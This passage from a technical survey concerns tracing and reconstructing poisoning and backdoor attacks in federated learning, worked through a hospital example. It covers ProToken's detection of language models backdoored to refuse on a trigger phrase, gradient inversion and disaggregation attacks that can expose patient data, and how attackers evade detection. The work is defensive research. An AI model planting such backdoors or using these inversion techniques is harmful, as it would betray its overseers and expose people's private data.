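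Here $w_k$ are the weights of the same neuron in client $k$'s model, and $p_k$ is the client's share of the data. TraceFL runs the input through the global model and computes each client's contribution to every active neuron. It multiplies each contribution by the gradient of the prediction with respect to the neuron's output, which reduces the contributions from neurons with little influence on the prediction. It then sums each client's contributions, emphasizing later layers, and ranks the clients by these totals.

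In the hospital example, the white-square parameter has reached 1.0 after fifty rounds, and all five hospitals start the next round from that value. Hospital 3 raises it to 1.10 while the others leave it unchanged. On the radiologist's scan, hospital 3 then contributes 0.22 through this parameter and each of the others 0.20, so hospital 3 narrowly ranks first. If hospital 3 had trained honestly in that round, all five would have contributed about 0.20, and the calculation would not have revealed who planted the backdoor. FLForensics is less vulnerable to this problem because it adds up evidence from many rounds.

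Gill and colleagues report that TraceFL finds the responsible client about 99% of the time, on images and text and with up to 1,000 clients, ten of which take part in each round. For correct predictions, they count a client as responsible if it holds training data with the predicted label. This definition makes sense for giving credit, but applying it to errors could blame the same honest clients that FLForensics is designed to clear. If the model calls the radiologist's scan healthy, naming hospital 1 would count as correct because it has many healthy patients.

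In a second test, closer to poisoning, the researchers gave one of ten clients false labels for a single class, for example by relabelling tissue around a tumour as fat. TraceFL identified the client responsible for the resulting errors 99.3% of the time across 18 settings. FedDebug, an earlier tool by the same group, did so 32% of the time on images, although it was built to find a faulty model rather than to explain a particular prediction. The test involved only one faulty client, which took part in the round under examination, and did not include backdoors or attackers trying to avoid detection.

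### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also use federated training to fine-tune a language model on data they don't want to share. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends neuron provenance to this case. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so ProToken scores the clients for every token and adds up the results. To save computation, it uses only two layers in each of the last few blocks of the network. It runs each client's version of a layer on the input the layer received in the global model, and multiplies the output by the gradient of the chosen token's score.

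Gill and colleagues tested ProToken on four models with 270 million to 1 billion parameters, using medical, financial, mathematical and programming data. Two of six clients trained the model to refuse any request that contained a trigger phrase. ProToken ranked one of these two first in 98.6% of cases on average. Its accuracy was as low as 40% in some settings during the first round or two, when the model had barely learned the backdoor.

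Naming either culprit counted as a success, so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. The method needs the gradients to do much better than that. When the researchers examined single layers, accuracy averaged 66% with the gradients and 36% without them.

In a larger test, 25 of 55 clients were malicious and ten clients took part in each round. ProToken ranked a malicious client first in 92% of cases for one model and 95% for another, compared with about 45% for guessing. A case counted as a success even if ProToken didn't find every malicious client, but the scores of malicious and honest clients were clearly separated in both tests. ProToken took one to two seconds per answer in the smaller test, so the main obstacle for an investigator is likely to be that the server may not have kept the clients' models.

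### When the server sees only the sum

FLForensics, TraceFL and ProToken need each client's own update or model, so they don't work with secure aggregation. The server can still multiply the sum of the updates by the gradient, which gives the sum of the clients' unscaled scores. In the toy example, the five first scores add up to 0.025, which doesn't identify any one hospital.

Clients could send the server some other signal alongside the masked update. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) monitors the training loss that each client reports, looking for sudden jumps or a lack of progress. The method was tested with five clients, one of which reported false losses. Hospital 3 would be harder to catch this way, because it follows the normal training procedure on its false examples and can report a normal loss.

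## Reconstructing what a poisoned update contained

Once the scores point to hospital 3, investigators will want to know what it trained on. The server stores hospital 3's updates and the global models they started from, but none of the hospital's scans. Investigators might still report which label the attacker targeted, what the trigger looks like, or what the poisoned examples were. Each finding needs different evidence, and the examples are by far the hardest to establish.

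### When the answer is exact

A fully connected layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$, so neuron $i$ computes $z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j+b_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the loss rises with $z_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i\,x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}=\delta_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_j=\frac{\partial \ell/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial \ell/\partial b_i}.$$

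If a neuron's weight gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and its bias gradient is 0.2, dividing the first by the second gives the input, (3, −1). The bias gradient must not be zero, a condition that *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) includes in its formal statement of the result. If the client took a single training step, its update is the gradient times $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the factor $-\eta$ cancels in the ratio. Multiplying the update by five would not hide the input either, because the five also cancels.

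*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula works for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network. In an image classifier, this layer usually comes last, so the formula gives the features that earlier layers extracted, not the image. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) extends the calculation backwards through the convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image.

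The formula needs a single example, but clients usually train on batches. If a second example has input (1, 1) and a bias gradient of 0.1, the weight gradients add up to (0.7, −0.1) and the bias gradients to 0.3. The ratio is then (2.33, −0.33), a blend of the two inputs. If the second bias gradient were −0.1 instead, the ratio would be (5, −3), which does not lie between the inputs. *ARES* (2026) describes the ratio as a weighted average of the inputs. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) uses the more exact term "affine combination", meaning the coefficients add up to 1 but can be negative.

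An example in a batch can still be recovered exactly if it is the only one that activates a particular neuron. A dishonest server can arrange this by inserting a specially designed layer before training. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack with batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images and recovered 60 of the 64 exactly. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) also assumes a dishonest server as the worst case. An investigator can't use this method afterwards, because the stored updates come from a model without that layer. A server that inserted the layer in advance would be attacking every hospital, and the hospitals could notice by inspecting the model.

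### Which labels the client used

Labels are easier to recover than images. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class score is $p-y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class, so only the label's entry is negative. Suppose that early in training the model gives one of hospital 3's poisoned scans a 10% probability of "healthy" and 90% of "diseased". The false label is "healthy", so the gradient is (0.1 − 1, 0.9 − 0), or (−0.9, 0.9). These two numbers are also the bias gradients of the last layer, so the server can read the label from them.

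Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, applied this rule to the last layer's weights and identified every label correctly on three datasets. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) later found that the method does not always reach 100%. It also needs a separate gradient for each example. For a batch of $B$ examples, Zhang and Chow (2024), in *GDBR*, estimate how many have each label:

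$$\lambda = B\,(\bar p-\bar g)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of examples with a given label, $\bar p$ is the average probability that the model gives that label, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient for its score. If the average probability of "healthy" in a batch of 32 scans is 0.50 and the average gradient is −0.10, about 19 of the scans have that label.

The server can't observe $\bar p$, so Zhang and Chow estimate it by running 1,000 other examples through the model. They treat the predictions as nearly the same for every example in the batch, which is reasonable at the start of training but not for a finished classifier. Their main result is that encrypting the last layer does not protect the labels, because an attacker can approximate the missing gradient from an earlier layer.

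If half of hospital 3's patients were healthy, relabelling 400 of its 4,000 scans raised the share of "healthy" labels from 50% to 60%. In a batch of 32, the average number of "healthy" labels would rise from 16 to about 19. Chance alone typically shifts the count by about three, so the investigators would need many batches. They would also need to know that hospital 3 had not scaled its update. Multiplying the gradient of −0.10 by five makes it −0.50, and the formula would then give the result that all 32 scans were labelled "healthy".

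Accuracy can also depend on the network. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) tested two older methods, LLG and iLRG, on gradients summed over about 5,000 examples. LLG stayed below 30% accuracy at every network depth tested, while iLRG reached 100% on ResNet-152 but only 30% on the smaller ResNet-18. Before relying on such a method, investigators should test it on their own network with data whose labels they know.

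In the hospital case, the misclassified scan suggests that the target label is "healthy", and pasting the square onto other scans can confirm it. Label inference can also show that hospital 3 trained on an unusually large number of "healthy" labels. It can't establish that the labels were false, since a screening programme could also produce that many. It would also miss a clean-label attack, which leaves the count unchanged.

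### Searching for the images

When no formula gives the image, investigators can search for one that would have produced the same gradient. This is gradient inversion, which *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) introduced in its optimisation form. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient this "image" would produce in the stored model, and compares it with the client's gradient. It then adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The version by Geiping and colleagues minimises

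$$1-\frac{\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g}{\lVert\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}+\lambda_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient. The fraction compares only the directions of the gradients, because their lengths mostly reflect how far training has progressed. The last term, total variation, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours smooth images, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{TV}}$ sets how strongly. With this method, Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from a trained ResNet-152 network, and even a few images from a batch of 100.

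Recent evaluations are less encouraging for an investigator. Guo and colleagues found that larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and further training make the images harder to recover. A batch of 32 greyscale scans of 224 by 224 pixels has 1.6 million unknown pixel values, and the client sends only one combined gradient for the whole batch. Wei and colleagues also report that early rounds reveal more than later ones, so the earliest stored updates are the best place to start.

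Examples with the same label are especially hard to separate because their gradients are similar. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, Guo and colleagues found that the squared error was about six times as large when all four had the same label as when all the labels differed. Hospital 3's poisoned scans all have the label "healthy". However, Wei and colleagues describe successful reconstructions of 16 faces or digits from only one or two classes. The difference may arise because images within those classes look much alike, and chest scans may too.

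#### Several local steps

Hospitals usually take many training steps before sending an update. With 4,000 scans and batches of 32, one pass through the data takes 125 steps. The update combines 125 gradients, each computed on a slightly different model, and the server never receives the intermediate models. To invert the update properly, investigators would have to simulate the hospital's local training for every candidate set of images. Label inference also becomes less reliable, because the predicted probabilities change from step to step.

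Guo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, measuring image similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. SSIM ranged from 0.30 to 0.53 when the server knew the client's training settings and simulated them, and from 0.13 to 0.23 when the server treated the update as a single gradient. The hospitals' server would know the prescribed settings, but hospital 3 may have used others.

#### Compression and noise

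Clients often compress their updates, for example by sending only the largest entries. Each missing entry removes a constraint on the reconstructed images, and the simplest way to infer labels fails without the last layer's gradients. Clients that fine-tune with LoRA also send less, because they train only a small set of added parameters. Guo and colleagues could still recover small images from such updates, but not large ones.

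Noise can make even the exact formula give badly wrong results. In the example with a bias gradient of 0.2, an error of 0.1 in that gradient changes the recovered input from (3, −1) to either (2, −0.67) or (6, −2). The same error in $\bar g$ changes the label count in a batch of 32 by about three. Averaging over many rounds can correct the count if the hospital's mix of labels stays the same.

#### Modern networks

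Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker nearly ideal conditions, with one image, one training step and a known label. Of the five modern image classifiers they tested at full resolution, only Swin-T leaked an image with recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. They tested only one image per setting, but chose it because it was easy to recover.

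Valadi and colleagues explicitly exclude common medical setups from their conclusion, since small networks and low-resolution images resemble the cases they found vulnerable. Small design choices also matter. They recovered recognisable content from batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images with a version of ResNet-18 that normalises values before each convolution, but not with the version that normalises them afterwards. The hospitals' classifier is about the size of ResNet-18, so its exact design could determine whether a single-step update is vulnerable.

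Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales values by the mean and variance of the current batch, and clients may also send running averages of these statistics with their updates. Investigators can use these averages to recover the batch's own statistics. With the usual setting, each new running average is 90% old value and 10% current batch, so if a running mean rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the batch mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to improve their reconstructions, but it is exact only for a single local step. If hospital 3 took 125 steps per round, investigators probably still could not reconstruct its scans.

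### Recovering the trigger

The finished model still responds to the trigger, so investigators can look for it without any client's update. Neural Cleanse, the tool that failed on eyeglasses and malware in the centralized tests, searches for a small patch that turns clean images into the target label. It adjusts a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, to minimise

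$$\ell\big((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot t,\;y_a;\,w\big)+\sigma\sum m.$$

The second term keeps the patch small. This works for simple patches but often fails for other triggers, such as photo filters or slight distortions of the whole image.

Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, add the evidence that an investigation starts with. Their method, Beagle, uses the model, about ten inputs that set off the backdoor, 100 clean images and an image generator. It also needs the correct and the target labels. Beagle splits each attack input into a clean image and a trigger as follows:

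1. It guesses a trigger and removes it from the attack input.
2. The generator turns the noisy remainder into a natural-looking image.
3. Beagle removes that image from the attack input to get a better estimate of the trigger.
4. It pastes the trigger back onto the restored image and onto the clean images, and measures the errors.

The method repeats these steps to reduce the errors. The restored image plus the trigger should match the attack input, the trigger should cause the wrong label on every image, and the model should classify the restored image correctly without the trigger.

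To remove a patch trigger, Beagle solves the blending formula for the original pixel. If a trigger with a value of 1.0 covers a pixel of 0.2 at 30% strength, the result is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44, and the original is recovered as (0.44 − 0.30) / 0.7 = 0.2. Hospital 3's opaque square has a strength of 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and can't recover the tissue underneath. Whatever the generator puts there is invented. For triggers that alter the whole image, Beagle instead treats each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant.

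Cheng and colleagues report that the recovered triggers caused the wrong label 96% of the time, compared with 45% for Februus, an earlier tool that cuts out the suspicious area. They also repaired models by retraining them on correctly labeled images that carried the recovered trigger, which reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 99% to 5% and ordinary accuracy from 91% to 88%.

The radiologist has only one suspicious scan, so the hospitals would have to search their records for more. That search is hardly necessary when the trigger is a plain white square, because an investigator can crop it out and test it. Beagle is more useful when the trigger is hard to see.

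Beagle can also compare incidents. It sorted 35 models, backdoored with seven types of attack, into 11 groups that matched the type of attack or the particular trigger image. A match suggests a shared technique but not necessarily a shared attacker, since anyone can copy a published attack. Cheng and colleagues also used the groups to build scanners for other models. The scanners worked well on familiar types of trigger, but those built from patches and filters did no better than guessing on models with a distortion trigger.

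A recovered pattern does not by itself prove that someone planted a backdoor. When Cheng and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 models for distortion triggers, the patterns they found caused the chosen error 80% of the time on average in clean models, compared with 94% in backdoored ones. Investigators should therefore run the same search on comparable clean models. If the comparison suggests the trigger was planted, they can paste it onto other scans to create more misclassification events and score the clients on all of them.

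### Why a reconstruction is not proof

Even if gradient inversion produces a scan with a tumour and a white square, the scan may not be a copy of a file at hospital 3, because other images could have produced the same gradient. In the earlier batch of two, the inputs (3, −1) and (1, 1), with bias gradients of 0.2 and 0.1, gave totals of (0.7, −0.1) and 0.3. The inputs (2, 1) and (3, −3), with the same two bias gradients, give the same totals. A real network has many neurons, which rule out most such alternatives but not necessarily all.

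Valadi and colleagues found signs of this problem in several modern networks. They started the search from the correct image with some noise added, and the result was only about as good as the starting point. So investigators who expect a white square and start from a scan that has one may get the square back whatever the update contained.

Image generators make the problem worse. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that they appeal because they limit the search to images the generator can make, which leaves far fewer possibilities. But a generator trained on chest scans will produce a convincing chest scan from almost any input. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise, one generator-based method still produced plausible images of the right class because it had the label. Investigators can use the same test as a control, and if noise produces a similar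 image, the reconstruction is worthless as evidence.

Even without a generator, Geiping and colleagues saw reconstructions from trained networks drift towards typical features of their class. A poisoned scan shows diseased tissue with the label "healthy", so a similar drift could make the tissue look healthier and hide the mismatch that investigators want to find. Objects in the reconstructions also moved or appeared twice, so the position of the square would be unreliable too.

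A poisoned update may also not match any set of training examples. In the ALIE attack, for instance, malicious clients compute their updates by solving an optimisation problem. Gradient inversion would still return the image that fits best. A poor fit suggests that no matching examples exist, but it can also mean that the search failed.

Investigators can sometimes show that no training data could have produced an update. The entries of $p-y$ always add up to zero, so under plain gradient descent the changes in the last layer's biases must too. No set of scans could make that procedure raise the biases for both "healthy" and "diseased". After one step on a batch of 32, every row of a fully connected layer's weight gradient is a combination of the same 32 inputs. If more than 32 rows are linearly independent, no batch of that size produced them. This second check needs a layer with more than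 32 neurons, and it doesn't work for convolutional layers, where each image contributes many patches. It is also usually useless after 125 steps, because thousands of inputs have contributed by then.

Passing these checks does not prove that an update is genuine, since an attacker can design one that satisfies them. A client can also compute a valid gradient from a synthetic scan or a picture from the web. A reconstruction is therefore more useful as a lead for searching hospital 3's disks than as proof. If the search turns up suspicious files, investigators can train the stored global model on them and compare the resulting update with the stored one. This is a more direct test than inversion.

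### The patients in the data

Hospital 3's poisoned scans are real patients' scans with a square added, and its updates also reflect 3,600 unaltered scans. An inversion method good enough to reveal the poison could also expose any of these patients. Using the other hospitals' updates as controls would put their patients at risk too, although nobody suspects those hospitals. Large batches, many local steps and noise make inversion harder, which protects patients but also helps the poisoner avoid detection. Secure aggregation leaves no individual update to invert.

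Investigators can limit the intrusion by recovering the trigger first, since this requires only the model and a few scans that the hospitals can choose to provide. Label counts reveal less than images, though a hospital may still consider its share of diseased patients confidential. Inversion would then be a last resort, and a court-ordered search of hospital 3's disks might yield better evidence while exposing fewer people at other hospitals.

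The risk of inversion has already affected a medical project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated training to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded in 2023 that the local models might contain sensitive information that inversion could expose, and the project went no further. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated training, provided someone assesses the specific risks. A consortium planning to use gradient inversion in investigations would have to tell its regulator that its stored updates may reveal patients' scans.

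## Finding the client when only sums of updates are visible

If the five hospitals use secure aggregation, the server has only the sum of all five updates for each round, so an investigator can't score or invert hospital 3's update separately. One sum isn't enough to identify the hospital responsible, but an investigator can do so by comparing sums over different sets of hospitals. The server can obtain these sums by dividing the hospitals into groups within a round, or by using rounds in which different hospitals take part.

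### Testing hospitals in groups

Xhemrishi and colleagues based FedGT on group testing, a technique introduced in a 1943 paper on finding the few defective members of a large population. A laboratory that expects few infections can pool several people's samples and test the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool.

In FedGT, the server assigns the clients to overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so it sees one combined model per group. It tests each combined model for signs of poisoning, works out which clients are probably malicious, and excludes them from the rest of training. The smallest example in the paper has five clients and two groups, so it fits the hospitals.

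FedGT records group membership in a matrix with one row per group and one column per hospital, where a 1 means the hospital belongs to the group. The rows here are 11010 and 01101, so group 1 contains hospitals 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains hospitals 2, 3 and 5. If hospital 3 is the only malicious one and the tests are accurate, group 1 passes and group 2 fails. That clears hospitals 1, 2 and 4 and leaves hospitals 3 and 5 as suspects. If hospital 2 is malicious instead, both groups fail and the results clear nobody. Hospital 2 alone would explain both failures, but so would hospitals 1 and 3 together.

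Real tests make mistakes, so FedGT works with probabilities. It considers every possible set of malicious clients and weighs each set by how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits the results. To illustrate, suppose each hospital has a 20% chance of being malicious, independent of the others, and each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is the error rate FedGT assumes. After the tests, the probabilities that each hospital is malicious are:

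| Hospital | Group 1 passes, group 2 fails | Both groups fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 32% |
| 2 | 5% | 62% |
| 3 | 49% | 32% |
| 4 | 2% | 32% |
| 5 | 49% | 32% |

FedGT has two ways to decide which clients to flag from these probabilities. The threshold version flags every client whose probability is high enough. The counting version estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of groups that passed, then flags that many clients, starting with the highest probabilities. If one of the two groups passes, the most likely number of malicious hospitals is one, so the counting version would have to flag just one of hospitals 3 and 5, which are tied for the highest probability.

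#### What the groups reveal

The server can add, subtract and scale the group sums, and some combinations may involve fewer clients than any group does. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT is as private as secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients in any combination that doesn't cancel completely. In the example, each group covers three hospitals. Subtracting one group's sum from the other's cancels hospital 2 and leaves the other four. No combination involves fewer than three hospitals, so $r=3$, compared with five under full secure aggregation.

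The proof assumes the server sees only the group sums. If the hospitals also used the same updates for an ordinary sum over all five, the server could subtract group 1 and get the sum of hospitals 3 and 5 alone. Excluding the culprit can reveal even more. If the server excludes hospital 3 and sums the same updates from hospitals 1, 2, 4 and 5, it can subtract group 1 and get hospital 5's individual update. To avoid this, the remaining hospitals should at least train again before they contribute to another sum.

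#### How the server tests a group

FedGT can use any test that works on a combined model. In the experiments, the server had 100 validation images. For targeted attacks, it measured how often each group's model recognised the attacked class and reduced the relevant last-layer weights to one number. It then clustered the groups on these two values, passed the groups in the cluster with the best recognition, and failed the rest.

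With this rule, at least one group always passes, so if every group contains a malicious client, the server clears a contaminated group. In the hospital example, both groups should fail if hospital 2 is the culprit, but this test can never produce that result.

The test also relies on the attack causing errors on ordinary images. The attacks in the study changed labels but used no trigger. With Hospital 3's backdoor, the model still classifies scans without the white square correctly, so the server would probably not detect the attack during training. Once the radiologist has reported the scan, the server could paste the square onto validation scans and test the group models again. But this works only if the server formed the groups during training and kept their sums, because nobody can recover the group sums from totals over all five hospitals.

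Even then, the investigator should compare each group's model with the global model from the start of the round, because late in training the global model already contains the backdoor and both groups' models would misclassify scans with a square. In the simplified hospital example, hospital 3 adds 0.10 to the white-square parameter in each round. Averaged over the three members of group 2, this raises the parameter by 0.033 in that group's model, while the parameter in group 1's model doesn't change.

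#### How well FedGT works

The main experiments used 15 clients in eight groups of four, which gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients. With up to five malicious clients, the chance that every group contained at least one was at most 20%. The server ran the group tests in a single early round, which required about twice the usual communication.

On CIFAR-10, the malicious clients relabelled horses as deer. Xhemrishi and colleagues report how many horses the finished model then called deer:

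| Malicious clients | No defence | Counting version | Threshold version | Exactly the malicious clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 of 15 | 17.6% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 of 15 | 38.4% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

With five malicious clients, the threshold version almost stopped the attack. But overall accuracy fell to 76.5%, below the 78.1% with no defence, presumably because this version also excluded many honest clients.

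The published error rates are hard to use in an investigation because Xhemrishi and colleagues divide both missed culprits and false accusations by all 15 clients, rather than dividing the first by the number of guilty clients and the second by the number of innocent ones. For targeted attacks, the average of the two rates ranged across datasets from 8.1% to 8.8% for the counting version and from 10.5% to 19.8% for the threshold version. Taken literally, 8.8% means that the counting version misjudged about 2.6 of the 15 clients. Since at most five were malicious, a server that accused nobody would do about as well on this measure. The paper does not report how many of the mistakes were false accusations.

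The medical dataset, made up of photographs of skin lesions, shows why that matters. The clients' data differed widely, and the malicious clients relabelled melanomas as moles. The group tests were wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% on CIFAR-10. Yet with three malicious clients, the counting version's model misclassified only 18.7% of melanomas as moles, compared with 21.3% for a model trained without exactly those three clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT also removed honest clients whose unusual data harmed the model. Removing those clients may be good for patients, but an investigator who relied on the same output would accuse an innocent hospital.

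FedGT suits small consortia because the exact decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. The researchers also tested 30 clients in 12 groups of six, but a system with thousands of phones would need an approximate decoder.

### When attendance changes between rounds

Sums can also expose individual clients when nobody has formed groups on purpose. Suppose the three clients from the masking example send the same updates, 2, 5 and −1, in every round. Clients 1 and 2 attend the first round, clients 2 and 3 the second, and clients 1 and 3 the third. The server receives sums of 7, 4 and 1. Together these sums include each client's update twice, so the three updates add up to 12 / 2 = 6. Subtracting each round's sum from 6 gives the absent client's update (−1, 2 and 5, in that order), even though secure aggregation worked correctly in every round.

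Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, turned this into an attack on privacy. They write the sums from all rounds as

$$G_{\text{sums}}=P\,G_{\text{clients}},$$

where each row of $P$ has a 1 for every client that took part in that round and a 0 for every other client. In their setting, the server doesn't know $P$. It has only device statistics, such as how often each phone trained in every block of ten rounds, which operators collect to check that training doesn't drain batteries. For each phone, the attack searches for a pattern of attendance that fits both these counts and the sums. With 1,024 simulated clients, a tenth of whom took part in each round, it recovered the attendance exactly from 2,048 rounds. The hospitals' server already has a list of who completed each round, so it could skip the search and solve for the updates directly.

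The attack assumes that a client's updates stay similar from round to round. In the main experiments, the server ensured this by sending the same model every round, so the model stopped learning. When Lam and colleagues let training continue normally, with 100 clients and 200 rounds, success depended on how many steps each client took before sending its update. With up to 16 steps, the attack recovered all of the attendance. With 32 steps it recovered between 30% and 52%, and with 64 or more it recovered none. These results are for a low learning rate. At ten times that rate, the attack usually failed.

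When the hospitals take 125 steps per round, the server could still try to solve for each hospital's average update, because it knows which ones took part in each round. But the changes between rounds would distort the answer.

Lam and colleagues suggest adding noise to the updates or the device statistics, or collecting fewer statistics. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, suggest having every client take part in every round, or hiding who took part. A server can also keep clients in fixed batches that always take part together, since the sums then reveal at most the total for each batch. All these measures would also make an investigation harder.

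### Influence scores from sums

An investigator may not need the individual updates. Because the unscaled influence score is linear, the server can compute the total score of a round's members from the sum of their updates:

$$-\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x_a,y_a;w_t)\cdot\sum_{i\in C_t}g_t^{(i)}=\sum_{i\in C_t}s_{i,t}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$ and $s_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s score in that round. If the clients' scores stay roughly constant and different clients take part in different rounds, the server can solve for each client's score. This follows from the formulas, but no one seems to have published a test of it as a way to trace poisoning.

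Suppose three of the five hospitals attend each round, and the server computes these scores:

| Hospitals in the round | Score of their sum |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 5 | −1.5 |
| 2, 4, 5 | −1.5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | −1.5 |

The three rounds that include both hospitals 4 and 5 have a total score of −2. This total includes the scores of hospitals 1, 2 and 3 once each and the combined score of hospitals 4 and 5 three times. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 together score 1, so hospitals 4 and 5 together score (−2 − 1) / 3 = −1. Subtracting −1 from each of the three rounds' scores gives −0.5 for hospital 1, −0.5 for hospital 2 and 2 for hospital 3. The last round then gives −0.5 for hospital 4, which leaves −0.5 for hospital 5. Only hospital 3 has a positive score, so it alone pushed the model towards the error.

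The server can repeat the calculation with an input that the attacker did not target, as FLForensics does, to avoid blaming an honest hospital that has many healthy patients. However, it can't scale each update to length 1, because it sees only sums of updates.

#### What can go wrong

Suppose hospital 3 trains honestly in the round with hospitals 4 and 5, so that its own score is −0.5 and the round's score is −1.5 instead of 1. Solving the five equations now gives 0.33 for hospitals 1, 2, 3 and 5, and −2.17 for hospital 4. Hospital 3 gets the same score as three innocent hospitals, and because the solution fits all five rounds perfectly, the investigator has no sign that it is wrong.

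More rounds help. The five hospitals can form ten different groups of three. If the server has one round with each group, it has more equations than unknowns and can choose the scores that fit best:

$$\hat u=(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v$$

Here $A$ records attendance, $v$ contains the scores of the sums, and $\hat u$ contains the hospitals' estimated scores. With the same single honest round, hospital 3 now scores 1.58, hospitals 1 and 2 score −0.08, and hospitals 4 and 5 score −0.92. The equations no longer fit exactly, so the investigator can infer that a hospital's behaviour changed.

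Scores also drift even when no client changes its behaviour. As the model learns the error, the gradient of the event shrinks, and so do all the scores. The server can correct for this by dividing each round's score by the length of that gradient, which is the same for every client in the round, but it can't correct for changes in the clients' updates or for the random order in which they train on their data. If the server adds noise for differential privacy, it will need even more rounds to average the noise out.

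If all five hospitals attend every round, the server gets the same equation each time and learns only the total of their scores. To separate the scores, the server would have to leave some hospitals out of some rounds. With phones, there are far too few rounds for this to work. The Japanese Gboard model trained for 3,000 rounds with 8.5 million contributing phones, which would give 3,000 equations for 8.5 million unknown scores.

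#### The closest experiment

Pejó and colleagues set up the same kind of equations to estimate the quality of each client's data, using the improvement in the model's accuracy in each round. (They say that fewer rounds than clients leaves no exact solution and more rounds leaves many, but the reverse is true.) They used a points system rather than relying on solutions to these equations, because improvements naturally shrink as training progresses. The clients in a round gain a point if that round improved the model more than the previous one did. They lose a point if it improved the model less than the next one did, and another if it made the model worse.

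The researchers tested whether this exposes sabotage by having one client reverse its gradients. When two of five clients took part in each round, the saboteur averaged between −28 and −31 points after 100 rounds, depending on the dataset and network, while honest clients averaged between −3 and −5. When ten of 100 clients took part in each round, the saboteur was only 1.4 to 5 points behind the others. Attendance alone can therefore expose one saboteur in a small group, but the signal weakens quickly as the group grows. Hospital 3's backdoor barely affects ordinary accuracy, so it would be harder to find this way, and influence on the reported scan is a more suitable measure.

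### Asking the clients to measure

Each client knows its own update, which the server can't see. After each round, hospital 3 can subtract its update from the new global model and see how the model would perform without it. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score clients under secure aggregation when all of them take part in every round.

Let $M_0$ be the model before the round, $M$ the model after it and $U_i$ client $i$'s weighted update, and let $v$ measure performance on a test set that all clients share. The simplest score, leave-one-out, is $v(M)-v(M-U_i)$. A second score, Fair-Private, averages this with $v(M_0+U_i)-v(M_0)$, the improvement from adding only client $i$'s update to the old model. It then rescales the clients' scores so that they add up to $v(M)$.

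The researchers compared these scores with an approximation of the Shapley value, which averages what a client adds to every possible group of other clients. Computing this value requires access to individual updates. In tests with nine clients on three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with the approximation was 0.89 to 0.94 for Fair-Private and 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out.

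For an investigation, the test set would again need scans with the white square. Suppose the model classifies 80% of such scans correctly before a round. Each honest hospital adds 2 percentage points, hospital 3 takes away 10, and the effects add up, so the new model gets 78% right. Without hospital 3 it would get 88% right, so hospital 3's leave-one-out score is 78 − 88 = −10. But only hospital 3 can calculate this score, and it could report +2 like everyone else.

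#### Scores from everybody else

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues try to prevent such lies with a score called Everybody-Else, which uses only the other clients' reports. Each client $j$ reports the measurements needed for

$$R_j=\big[v(M)-v(M_0+U_j)\big]+\big[v(M-U_j)-v(M_0)\big],$$

which describes what all the clients except $j$ contributed. Before rescaling, client $i$'s score is the sum of the other clients' reports divided by $2(N-1)^2$, where $N$ is the number of clients.

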